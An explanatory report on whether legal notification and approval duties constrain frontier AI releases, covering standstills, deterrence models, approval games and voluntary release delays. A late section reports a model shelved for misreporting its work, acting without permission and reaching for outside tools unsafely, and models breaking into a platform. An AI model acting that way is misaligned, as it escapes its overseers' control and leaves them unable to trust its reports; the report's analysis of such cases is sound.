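# Do legal approval and notification requirements constrain the release of frontier AI models?

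## What kinds of legal duty can apply before a model is released?

Pre-release regulation of AI consists of the laws and official procedures that a developer must follow before making a powerful AI model available to others. Some rules require only a written document, while others forbid release until a government agency approves it. By the end of 2025, the European Union, California and New York had adopted laws aimed at the most capable models (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). Medicines, aircraft, chemicals and company mergers have gone through similar checks for decades, as have ordinary activities such as opening a café or felling a tree.

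### Frontier models and how they come into use

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a licensing system, uses nearly the same definition and puts the cost of training each of that year's most capable models at over a hundred million dollars, which is why few firms make them. Because the highest capability keeps rising, each law has to set its own threshold for the models it covers.

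A developer's own staff are usually the first to use a new model. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Unlike a model still in development, an internally deployed model is doing real work. Staff often use versions with fewer safeguards than the public gets, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. The company may also let the model read its private code or start training runs, which an outside customer could not do.

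Release means making the model available outside the developer. In a staged release, the developer opens the model to a limited group and only later to the public. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 this way in the summer of 2026, with a two-week gated rollout that De Mooy (2026) discusses in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. A public release lets anyone use the model through an app or a programming interface. The model stays on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can still add a filter, block a user or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that training has produced, and anyone can copy them and run the model outside the developer's control. No later order can recall those copies, so a law that relies on recalling dangerous products is of little use for open-weight models, and a law has to take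 effect before publication to work.

The stage at which a duty begins therefore matters. Kwon and Casper found that enforcement of one proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would start only with external release, whatever the model did inside the company before then. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, gives a more hopeful reading of legal language, noting that "deploy" could in most cases cover more than public or commercial release and that some definitions expressly include internal use. Even under a broad definition, the regulator would lack the information that users, journalists, researchers and competitors generate about a released model, because none of them can see a model that only employees use.

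### From writing things down to asking permission

The law can leave an activity alone or ban it outright, but most regulation falls in between. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) divides this regulation into activities that are "permitted until prohibited" and activities that are "prohibited until permitted". For AI models, it helps to distinguish five kinds of duty, from weakest to strongest.

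A documentation duty requires the developer to write or publish an assessment, but no regulator has to respond. For example, HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says in its guidance *Steps needed to manage risk* that anyone who employs five or more people must record the significant findings of a risk assessment: the hazards, who might be harmed and how, and what the employer is doing to control the risks. Work can start without an inspector reading the record.

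A notification duty requires the developer to tell a regulator about a model or a planned release. In England, for example, the founder of a new food business must register with the local authority at least 28 days before trading, as the Food Standards Agency's *Register a Food Business* explains. The authority cannot refuse the registration. After 28 days the owner may start trading even if no officer has been in touch, according to East Cambridgeshire District Council's *Register your business*. The duty therefore imposes a short wait, but the authority does not decide at the end of it whether the business may open.

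A consultation duty goes a little further, because the developer must seek the regulator's views before acting, though it does not need the regulator's consent. Cambridge City Council's *Risk assessments and safety policies* notes that employers in Britain must consult their employees, or the employees' representatives, on certain health and safety matters. These employers consult staff rather than a regulator, but they too make the final decision themselves.

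The next kind of duty is notification with a standstill period, a fixed time after the notice during which the developer may not proceed. English law treats many trees in conservation areas this way. An owner who wants to fell or prune one must give the council six weeks' written notice. The notice is not an application for consent, and the council cannot refuse it or attach conditions, according to Rushcliffe Borough Council's *Trees in Conservation Areas*. The council can, however, place a Tree Preservation Order on the tree during those six weeks. If it does not, the owner may go ahead.

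An approval requirement is the strongest of the five because the developer may not proceed until the regulator consents. For example, the owner of a tree under a preservation order needs the council's written consent to cut it, and the consent may carry conditions, according to the UK government's guidance *Tree Preservation Orders and trees in conservation areas*. The standstill for other trees exists largely to give the council time to place them under a preservation order. *Certified Safe* proposes an approval requirement for frontier AI modelled on aircraft certification. Under this proposal, a firm could not legally market a model, or in some cases even develop it, without explicit approval based on experiments that demonstrate its safety.

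A duty's name doesn't reliably show where it falls in this range. In a 2015 recommendation, *Designing Federal Permitting Programs*, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, defined a permit by its function. Under that definition, a permit grants permission for something the law would otherwise prohibit, even if the agency calls it something else, such as a "conditional exemption". One of the recommendation's examples is building on wetlands, where the US Army Corps of Engineers issues standing permits for whole categories of work. Some of these permits require the builder to send a notice, sometimes with detailed plans for limiting the damage, and the builder may then have to wait for direct authorisation. A notice requirement can therefore work as an approval requirement. There is a similar dispute over AI. De Mooy describes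 the US government's 2026 review framework as voluntary for companies, while Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system.

ACUS also advises agencies on which form to choose. A standing permission with little or no individual review is usually enough when an activity's effects are small and similar from case to case. ACUS favours case-by-case review when the effects are large or vary widely, or when the agency needs detailed information about the activity.

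### What separates two duties with the same name

Two laws that both require "notification" can differ in at least nine ways: what triggers the duty, when the developer must notify, whether it must then wait before release, what happens if the regulator doesn't respond, who bears the burden of proof, whether the regulator can stop the release, what the penalties are, what is made public, and whether decisions can be appealed.

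A duty's trigger determines which models and events it covers. The notice requirement for trees uses trunk size, which is easy to measure, and generally exempts trunks no more than 75 millimetres across at a height of 1.5 metres. AI legislation has often used the amount of computation in training, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. De Mooy accepts that such a measure is attractive because a developer can know the amount before training begins. But she objects that developers can stay just below the threshold, that better algorithms extract more capability from the same computation, and that further training of a finished model can add dangerous abilities without crossing the threshold. She would keep the threshold as a first screen and also test capabilities directly.

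Legal duties can apply at different stages before release. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator authorise a large model before training starts, monitor the training, and then check the results against requirements agreed along the way. A duty that applies only just before release comes after the developer has paid to develop the model and possibly used it internally for months. A deadline also needs a starting point. De Mooy complains that the US framework gives the government access for "up to thirty days" without defining when that period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when it ends.

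That last gap concerns what happens if the regulator doesn't respond in time, which may matter more than the length of the standstill. Under the US drug law of 1938, the Food and Drug Administration had 60 days to deny a new drug, and a firm that heard nothing could sell it. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962, as *Certified Safe* recounts. An understaffed regulator will let products through unread if silence counts as approval, and will hold up harmless ones if it counts as refusal. De Mooy wants release to go ahead when the time for an AI review expires, unless the government invokes a defined legal power and states its reasons.

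Legal duties differ in who bears the burden of proof. Under an approval requirement, the developer normally has to show that its model is acceptable, whereas under a standstill, the regulator has to find grounds for objecting before the period ends. Since the developer holds most of the evidence about a new model, a regulator that bears the burden starts at a disadvantage. The burden can also be divided in court. In an English tree case, the prosecutor must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, but an owner who claims an exemption must prove on the balance of probabilities that it applies.

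A stop power is a legal power to block, suspend, restrict or recall a release. Its effect depends largely on who holds it and what they must show to use it. English councils, for example, can ask a court for an injunction before anyone cuts a tree. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, which Anthropic shared with members of Congress in 2026, that would also require going to court. Under the bill, only the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

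Sanctions apply when a developer ignores the duty. If the fine is much smaller than the profit from an early release, the developer can treat it as a fee for releasing early. English tree law addresses this by requiring the court to consider any financial benefit from the offence when it sets the fine.

Publicity and appeal depend on each other, since a developer can hardly contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it. Councils must keep a public register of notices about trees in conservation areas, so neighbours can see what an owner proposes and what the council decided. De Mooy reports that the White House intends to keep its AI review framework secret. She asks at least for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the results were. She also wants developers to receive written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal to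 another authority.

### When a duty binds

A duty binds when it changes a developer's release decision. It can change whether the model is released, when, to whom, or with what safeguards. Suppose a law imposes a 30-day standstill and a developer notifies the regulator on 1 March. The standstill delays the release by three weeks if the firm would otherwise have released on 10 March, but causes no delay if the firm's own safety tests were going to run into April anyway. Even if the law doesn't affect the date, it could still bind on safeguards, for instance if the developer adds a filter before filing in the hope of avoiding questions. This would be an anticipatory effect, meaning a change the developer makes before any regulator acts.

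*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that states mostly keep their international agreements because they mostly sign agreements that ask little of them. Other scholars had seen the high rate of compliance and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate the mistake in this reasoning with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 percent has hurt the local orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that the cuts were harmless. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

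Every firm would also comply with an AI law that only wrote down what developers already do, but the law would not make any model come out later, to fewer people or with better safeguards. Downs and colleagues worked out what a more demanding rule would need, using a simple model of two countries that each start with a tariff of 100 percent. The threat of a trade dispute lasting two periods is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, but even the threat of a permanent dispute sustains a cut of only about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but in general, a rule needs a stronger sanction the further it pushes people from what they would prefer. Near-perfect compliance with a weakly enforced rule is therefore some reason to suspect that the rule is easy to meet. A rule can also affect a developer that breaks it, for example one that waits 20 days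 of a required 30 when it would otherwise have waited none.

Changing a release does not necessarily do any good. A three-week delay may give a developer time to fix a dangerous flaw, or it may only keep a useful tool from a hospital that needs it. Blocking a release can also move the risk somewhere less visible, if the developer keeps using the model internally with the lighter safeguards that Kwon and Casper describe.

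## How could a legal duty change a release decision, and how would we know?

A regulator can change a release most directly by refusing it. It can also delay one, because officials may take longer than the evidence warrants. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whom outsiders will judge once they know how the product turned out. This regulator limits or delays approval even when she is not waiting for new information.

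A regulator can also approve a release with conditions, such as requiring the developer to sell the model only to vetted customers or to filter certain requests. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) similarly treats drug approval as a matter of degree, with the regulator using a trial's results to decide how widely a company may market a treatment.

Some duties influence developers through people other than the regulator. If a developer has to publish a test showing that its model is good at breaking into computers, a bank may decide not to buy it and a legislator may propose a stricter law. If a company is liable for false statements and its published plan promises a safety test, it has to run the test, change the plan or risk a penalty, even if nobody has the power to stop the release.

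Disclosure can also discourage a developer from looking for evidence of harm. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and researching its harms. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market. It can fine the firm if there is proof of harm, and if there is none it can investigate or try to ban the product as a precaution. Suppose its powers lead it to the decisions that are best for society. When the expected harm is modest, it allows products whose harm is unknown, so the firm's research could only expose it to a fine. When the expected harm is large, it bans products whose harm is unknown, but proof of harm brings a fine that takes all the profit. Either way, the firm has no reason to do the research. One remedy is to cap the fine, so that a firm with evidence keeps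 some profit. The paper's analysis concerns products that a firm cannot easily modify, which fits an open-weight model better than one that the developer can still filter or retrain.

Developers may respond to any of these threats before the regulator acts. If a developer removes a dangerous capability before filing, the regulator may approve the application unchanged, even though the law has already changed the product. Anticipation can also make a product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a game in which two players put effort into an AI model and share its revenue. In this game, a legal safety minimum for one player can leave the model less safe than no regulation would if it is below the level the players would have reached anyway. A minimum at or above that level cannot backfire.

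### When it pays to wait

Most research on how the law deters price-fixing builds on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime, according to *The deterrent effect of competition authorities' work* (2017), a literature review by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In these models, a firm compares the extra profit from breaking the law with the punishment, discounted by the probability of getting caught. A developer facing a standstill could make the same comparison. It would wait if:

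cost of waiting < expected fine + expected loss from a forced withdrawal

In symbols, this is *v* × *d* < *p* × *F* + *q* × *w* × *v*, where *v* is the value of one day on the market, *d* is the length of the standstill in days, *p* is the probability that the developer is fined, *F* is the fine, *q* is the probability of a withdrawal, and *w* is the length of the withdrawal in days.

A hypothetical developer would earn $10 million a day from its new model but must wait 30 days to release it, so waiting costs $300 million. The table shows how the developer would respond to three threats. All the figures are invented.

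| Threat if it releases early | Expected loss | Does it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| A certain fine of $1 million | $1 million | No |
| A 30% chance of a fine of 3% of its $50 billion turnover | 0.3 × $1.5 billion = $450 million | Yes |
| A 60% chance of a 60-day withdrawal | 0.6 × 60 × $10 million = $360 million | Yes |

The large fine no longer deters early release if the chance of being fined falls below 20 percent, or if a day on the market is worth more than $15 million. Slow courts also weaken the deterrent. If the developer expects to pay after five years and discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the expected fine is worth about $279 million today, so the developer releases early.

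The threat of withdrawal can still deter the developer of a lucrative model, because the loss from withdrawal grows with the model's value. The daily value appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. A 60-day withdrawal therefore deters a developer from skipping a 30-day wait if the probability of withdrawal exceeds 50 percent, whether a day is worth $10 million or $100 million. This assumes that a day at launch is worth the same as a later day, which may be wrong in a market where new models quickly replace old ones. The withdrawal term is close to zero for an open-weight release, because nobody can recall the weights.

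The cost of waiting also depends on whether rivals must wait too. Suppose half of the $10 million a day comes from customers who would otherwise choose a competitor. If the law makes the competitor wait as well, waiting costs only $150 million, and a 15 percent chance of the $1.5 billion fine is enough to deter early release. If the law doesn't cover the competitor, the developer may lose those customers permanently, and waiting could cost more than $300 million.

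The threat of forced withdrawal can delay a release even when the law requires no waiting period. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, consider a firm that, without regulation, would release its product immediately and never withdraw it. They compare a rule that makes the firm pay for each day a harmful product is on the market with a rule that forces the product off the market once the evidence against it is strong enough. Both rules are set so that the product would leave the market at the same point. If testing is cheap enough, the firm tests for longer before release under forced withdrawal, because stronger favorable evidence at launch delays the point at which bad news could force the product off the market. A regulator could remove this pressure by promising not to reopen its decision. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and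 learning, with application to timing of merger control*, examine when such a promise makes sense, given that some information appears only after an activity has begun and undoing it is costly.

The inequality leaves out much of what influences a company. Breaking the law may damage the company's reputation with customers and staff, and a firm that wants government contracts may wait even without the threat of a fine. Review may also make customers more confident in a product they haven't tried. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) set out to model this effect in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*. The developer's own concern about harm matters most for judging whether the law changes its decision. If its managers would give up $320 million to avoid the harm that another month of testing might prevent, they would wait even without the law.

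### Approval as a game

The inequality also assumes that the developer will eventually get permission, so that waiting only loses time. Under an approval requirement, a developer has to pay for an evaluation without knowing whether the model will pass. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the example of a company that knows its drug is useless. If the drug has a 5 percent chance of passing the regulator's test by luck, and approval is worth $1 billion, the company would make $40 million on average by running a trial. (The figures imply that the trial costs $10 million.) In simulations from *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), companies with useless drugs don't apply when the reward is 5 times the cost of the trial, but do when it is 50 times the cost. With a 5 percent chance of success, a company breaks even when the reward is 20 times the cost. A successful frontier model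 could earn far more than a safety evaluation costs, so a test that dangerous models sometimes pass by luck would do little to discourage their developers from applying.

The regulator's standard therefore affects who applies as well as who passes, and *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) models the choice of standard with both effects included. Carpenter and Ting's earlier paper, *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), includes the firm's decision to apply in a fuller model of approval. Neither the firm nor the regulator knows the product's true quality, but the firm starts with a better estimate. The firm can pay for up to two trials, and the regulator also sees the results. At each stage, the firm can apply, abandon the product or run any remaining trial. The regulator can only accept or reject an application. Both want good products on the market, but the regulator has a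 higher standard, since a drug that barely works may still be profitable.

In a numerical example of the game, again with invented figures, quality runs from 0 to 1 and the regulator wants at least 0.32. Before any trials, expected quality is 0.30 for a strong product and 0.20 for a weak one, and these estimates carry as much weight as ten trial results. A success in the first trial raises the estimate to 4/11, or about 0.36, for a strong product and to 3/11, or about 0.27, for a weak one. The regulator would like to accept only the strong products, but it can see only that each applicant has had one success.

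Suppose three products in ten are strong. The regulator would reject every application if all firms with a success applied, because the average quality of applications would be about 0.31. It would accept every application if only firms with strong products applied, but then firms with weak products would apply too. In the equilibrium where firms apply early, firms with weak products apply about 59 percent of the time after a first success, which brings the average quality of applications to exactly 0.32. The regulator rejects just enough applications to make these firms indifferent between applying now and running another trial.

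The rejection rate depends on the cost of applying. If a trial costs 0.003 and an application 0.15, measured in the same units as quality, the regulator rejects 28 percent of these early applications. If the application cost falls to 0.10, the regulator rejects 41 percent, because the lower cost is less of a deterrent to firms with weak products. The regulator's standard and the share of weak products among the applications are the same in both cases. A rise in the rejection rate therefore does not by itself show that a regulator has become stricter.

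Carpenter and Ting found that the regulator in their game can deter the worst products but cannot screen out those just below its standard, and that it also rejects some strong products. *Certified Safe*, the licensing proposal, argues that approval regulation suits frontier AI partly because it is designed to counter the developer's information advantage. In Carpenter and Ting's game, approval reduces that advantage but does not remove it.

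Carpenter and Ting's model also predicts which firms benefit from mistaken approvals. After short development, mistaken approvals should be more common for firms with low testing costs, which are usually large and experienced, and after long development, for firms with high testing costs. They tested this on US drug approvals, using later safety warnings and withdrawals from foreign markets as signs of a mistake. Among larger firms, the prediction for long development held on both measures. The evidence for short development was weaker, and the only statistically significant estimate they report for it comes from a group of 18 drugs.

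AI developers run many of their tests privately, so an AI regulator may know less than the regulator in this game. The game also leaves out competing firms, monitoring after approval and the regulator's power to ask for more tests.

### Why refusal rates mislead

A refusal rate covers only the products that companies submit. Carpenter and Ting had reliable records for 16,723 drugs that had reached human trials under the US system. Companies had submitted 2,789 of them, or 16.7 percent, to the Food and Drug Administration, and had abandoned the others or left their status unresolved. Many of those others presumably failed for reasons unrelated to the regulator, so the share not submitted doesn't measure deterrence either.

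Merger control has the same problem. According to the CMA's review, a competition authority may have few cases because it misses harmful mergers or because companies no longer propose them. Walker (2017), the CMA's chief economic adviser, argues that if an authority blocked every harmful merger, nobody would propose one, and the authority's measured direct impact would be zero.

Researchers have surveyed companies and their lawyers to estimate how many mergers companies drop or change before a competition authority intervenes. In a 2005 Dutch survey, companies abandoned 6 percent of seriously considered mergers because of the competition authority and amended another 12 percent, all before notifying it. In a 2007 British survey of 234 competition lawyers, companies dropped or changed at least five mergers for each one that the authorities blocked or modified. In a parallel survey of companies,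 only a quarter of such decisions had involved outside legal advice, which suggests a ratio closer to 20 to 1.

These figures are rough. In the surveys the CMA reviewed, the share of mergers abandoned ranges from 4 to 18 percent, and the top figure comes from 6 mergers out of 33. Walker describes the survey answers as impressionistic. Lawyers who worked on European merger cases in the early 1990s told another group of researchers that clients had restructured deals because they expected objections, but none could recall advising on a deal abandoned for that reason. Some of the abandoned mergers would also have been harmless, so a high count is not necessarily a success.

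Counting the official conditions a regulator imposes can understate or overstate its influence. The Dutch companies that amended their mergers before notification did so without a formal order, so the count would miss those changes. But a company that expects to bargain may start with a worse proposal than it wants. The CMA's review describes a model by the economist Steven Salop in which an authority's willingness to settle encourages companies to make their mergers more harmful initially. An AI developer could similarly ask for an unrestricted public release, expecting the regulator to insist on the staged release it had already planned.

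### Finding out what would have happened

To measure an anticipatory effect, researchers need to estimate what developers would have done without the duty. One way is to use a change in the law that affects some releases but not others.

Suppose a notification duty with a standstill covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the legislature raises the threshold to 10²⁶. Models between the two thresholds no longer have to wait before release, while larger models still do. Researchers could measure the time between the end of training and release for both groups, before and after the change. If that time falls only for the smaller models, the duty was probably delaying them. *Wider Benefits of Competition Policy and Enforcement* (CMA, 2025) describes how Wollmann (2019) applied this method to a rise in the US threshold for notifying mergers. The result would apply to models between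 the thresholds and might not hold for the most powerful ones. Comparing models just above and just below a fixed threshold is less reliable, because developers can choose to stay below it. A cluster of models just below the threshold would show that developers were avoiding the duty, but not whether the duty made the covered models safer.

Researchers can test whether a standstill delays releases by looking at what happens when its length changes. If lawmakers cut it from 30 days to 15 and releases come about 15 days sooner, developers had been waiting for the standstill to end. If release dates don't move, the developers' own testing was probably taking up the time. Deadlines for the regulator, by contrast, can be used to test whether officials decide differently when time is running out, a question researchers have asked about drug reviews.

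Researchers could also study a law that changes what happens when the regulator misses its deadline, from letting the release proceed to blocking it. They could use the models that officials fail to review in time to measure how much inaction holds up releases. This would isolate the effect of the change only if the approval standard and the agency's staffing stayed the same, and if developers didn't change what they submit.

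Other studies measure deterrence using changes in how often authorities intervene in mergers. *The Deterrence Effects of US Merger Policy Instruments* compares US industries between 1986 and 1999. Where authorities had challenged a larger share of mergers, by blocking them or demanding remedies, companies later proposed fewer mergers between competitors. Higher rates of investigation or prohibition alone had no significant effect. *Effective European Antitrust*, by Clougherty, Duso and colleagues, covers European mergers from 1990 to 2009 and finds a robust effect only for remedies agreed in the first phase of review. Both results suggest that the type of intervention matters. However, the number of challenges depends partly on which mergers companies propose, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of enforcement on companies' behaviour.

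Even if no law has changed, researchers could compare countries by checking whether a developer releases the same model later in a country with a standstill than in one without. The comparison would miss any effect if the developer delayed the release everywhere to keep a single launch date. Countries also differ in ways besides the law in question. One study in the CMA's review compared Belgium with the Netherlands, which adopted a modern competition law several years later, and found that the Belgian law had no effect on profit margins. But Belgium had previously regulated prices, which may already have kept margins low.

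There may be too few frontier AI developers and releases for these statistical methods to give clear answers. A developer's internal records can help, particularly a launch plan written before its staff knew about the duty. If the plan was to release the model on 10 March without a filter, and the developer released it on 31 March with one, researchers can ask who made each change and when. Emails and test results from those three weeks are better evidence than a later public statement, because the company may want to blame the regulator for a delay its own engineers caused or take credit for a safeguard the regulator demanded.

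## What do developers do when no law makes them wait?

Developers of frontier models sometimes delay, limit or cancel a release even though no law requires it. Several have written their own rules about when a model is safe enough to release. These decisions and rules are the baseline for measuring the effect of a legal duty.

### Safety frameworks as internal gates

A safety framework is a company's published policy for managing the most serious risks from its models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI also signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework, to set its own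 thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it was to pause development and deployment. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still pairs thresholds with safeguards. One threshold is a model that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises at least its "ASL-3" protections, which include filters on what the model will answer, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways around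 the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights.

The threshold for automated AI research is harder to measure. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so developers who had been multiplying their effective computing power by 9 each year would now be multiplying it by 81. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to do security research, log its internal work more fully, test the model's behaviour and publish a report with outside review. It can do all of this while the model is in use, so the plans do not by themselves delay a release.

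Anthropic's own people decide whether to release a model. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, and every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report in which it explains why it went ahead with its models. When the explanation depends partly on marginal risk, meaning that a model adds little to the danger that already exists, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, Williams and Freund note. The trust is a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors. Since April 2026 it can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it can approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's public change log (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers a review that takes place before internal deployment.

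This resembles an approval requirement, except that the applicant and the regulator belong to the same company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi counts the vetoes held by senior executives, the board and the trust among the commitments that matter most, but he points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time. Some state laws now make published frameworks enforceable, though Anthropic addresses those laws in separate documents.

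### Releases held back without a legal order

Anthropic held back a model before it had a framework. Its chief executive, Amodei, said at CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the technology's safety.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited another model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, reports that Amodei wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is his own estimate, published months afterwards.

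In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own framework. With the right tools and access, the model could find new vulnerabilities and develop attacks on secure systems without human help, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company released Astra anyway, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

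Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than earlier ones at completing demanding tasks without human help. But it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

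Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that engineers want a model that doesn't give up on difficult tasks, but that a more persistent model may also be more willing to exceed its instructions. She said GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work, according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Jain also said that OpenAI sets an "extremely high bar" when it ships a model to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. That statement concerned public release, and a model that falls short of that bar may still be useful to OpenAI's own staff.

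OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Two of its models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face in July, and researchers and government officials were calling for stronger oversight. The timing of the cancellation was awkward, because the announcement came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products and where it competes with Anthropic for programmers. But a company loses less by waiting if it has other new models to sell, and OpenAI had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its range the week before and said more would follow soon.

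Anthropic went further and, by 30 November 2026, had paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei acknowledged "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The stated reason was that safeguards against misuse were not yet strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*.

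Anthropic also moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security for the weights and better alignment of the model's behaviour with what people intend. He says that no incident prompted the delay, and that six weeks is substantial when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

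Other explanations are possible, given the timing. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters that day, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). A coalition had just published a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the eve of the share sale, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had activated part of its RSP, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

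Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches points out that MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy, so the rise doesn't measure what investors thought of the delay.

Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. Anthropic kept selling new products and released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. The one piece of evidence from before the announcement is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, which listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so the blog accepts that Anthropic probably postponed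 something, but it doubts that the dates are as firm as the essay implies.

### Late reports and rewritten pledges

Other companies released models before publishing information about their safety. In 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before it published a model card, the document that normally describes a model and its safety tests. Google said this was because the early version was experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 without a model card and published one the following month. Before it did, an adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Without a model card, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed its safety tests, even if the company ran them.

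Even a company that follows its framework closely can miss a requirement and then change it. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra time had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months. Some tests had also left out a promised safety margin, meant to show that a model would stay below a threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic said its methods could not predict this confidently, and it updated the policy to note the problem. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The explanations may be sound, but Anthropic itself decided how to change the requirements it had missed.

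In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security requirement shortly before having to meet it. The ASL-3 standard had been meant to stop theft by all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. About a week later the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the RSP dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic had described the earlier policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It might now continue work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Some demanding safeguards, including security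 strong enough to stop theft by a hostile state, became recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's main defence is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It also argues that the old rules discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Figueroa and colleagues found a similar problem in their model of fines, where a firm avoids researching harms because the findings could be used against it.

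On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but said it was increasingly difficult to be confident about this. If the model had reached that threshold, the company would have had to publish an argument that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and removed the obligation. Anthropic had already committed to writing reports on sabotage risk for its most capable models, and the new Risk Reports may cover some of the same material.

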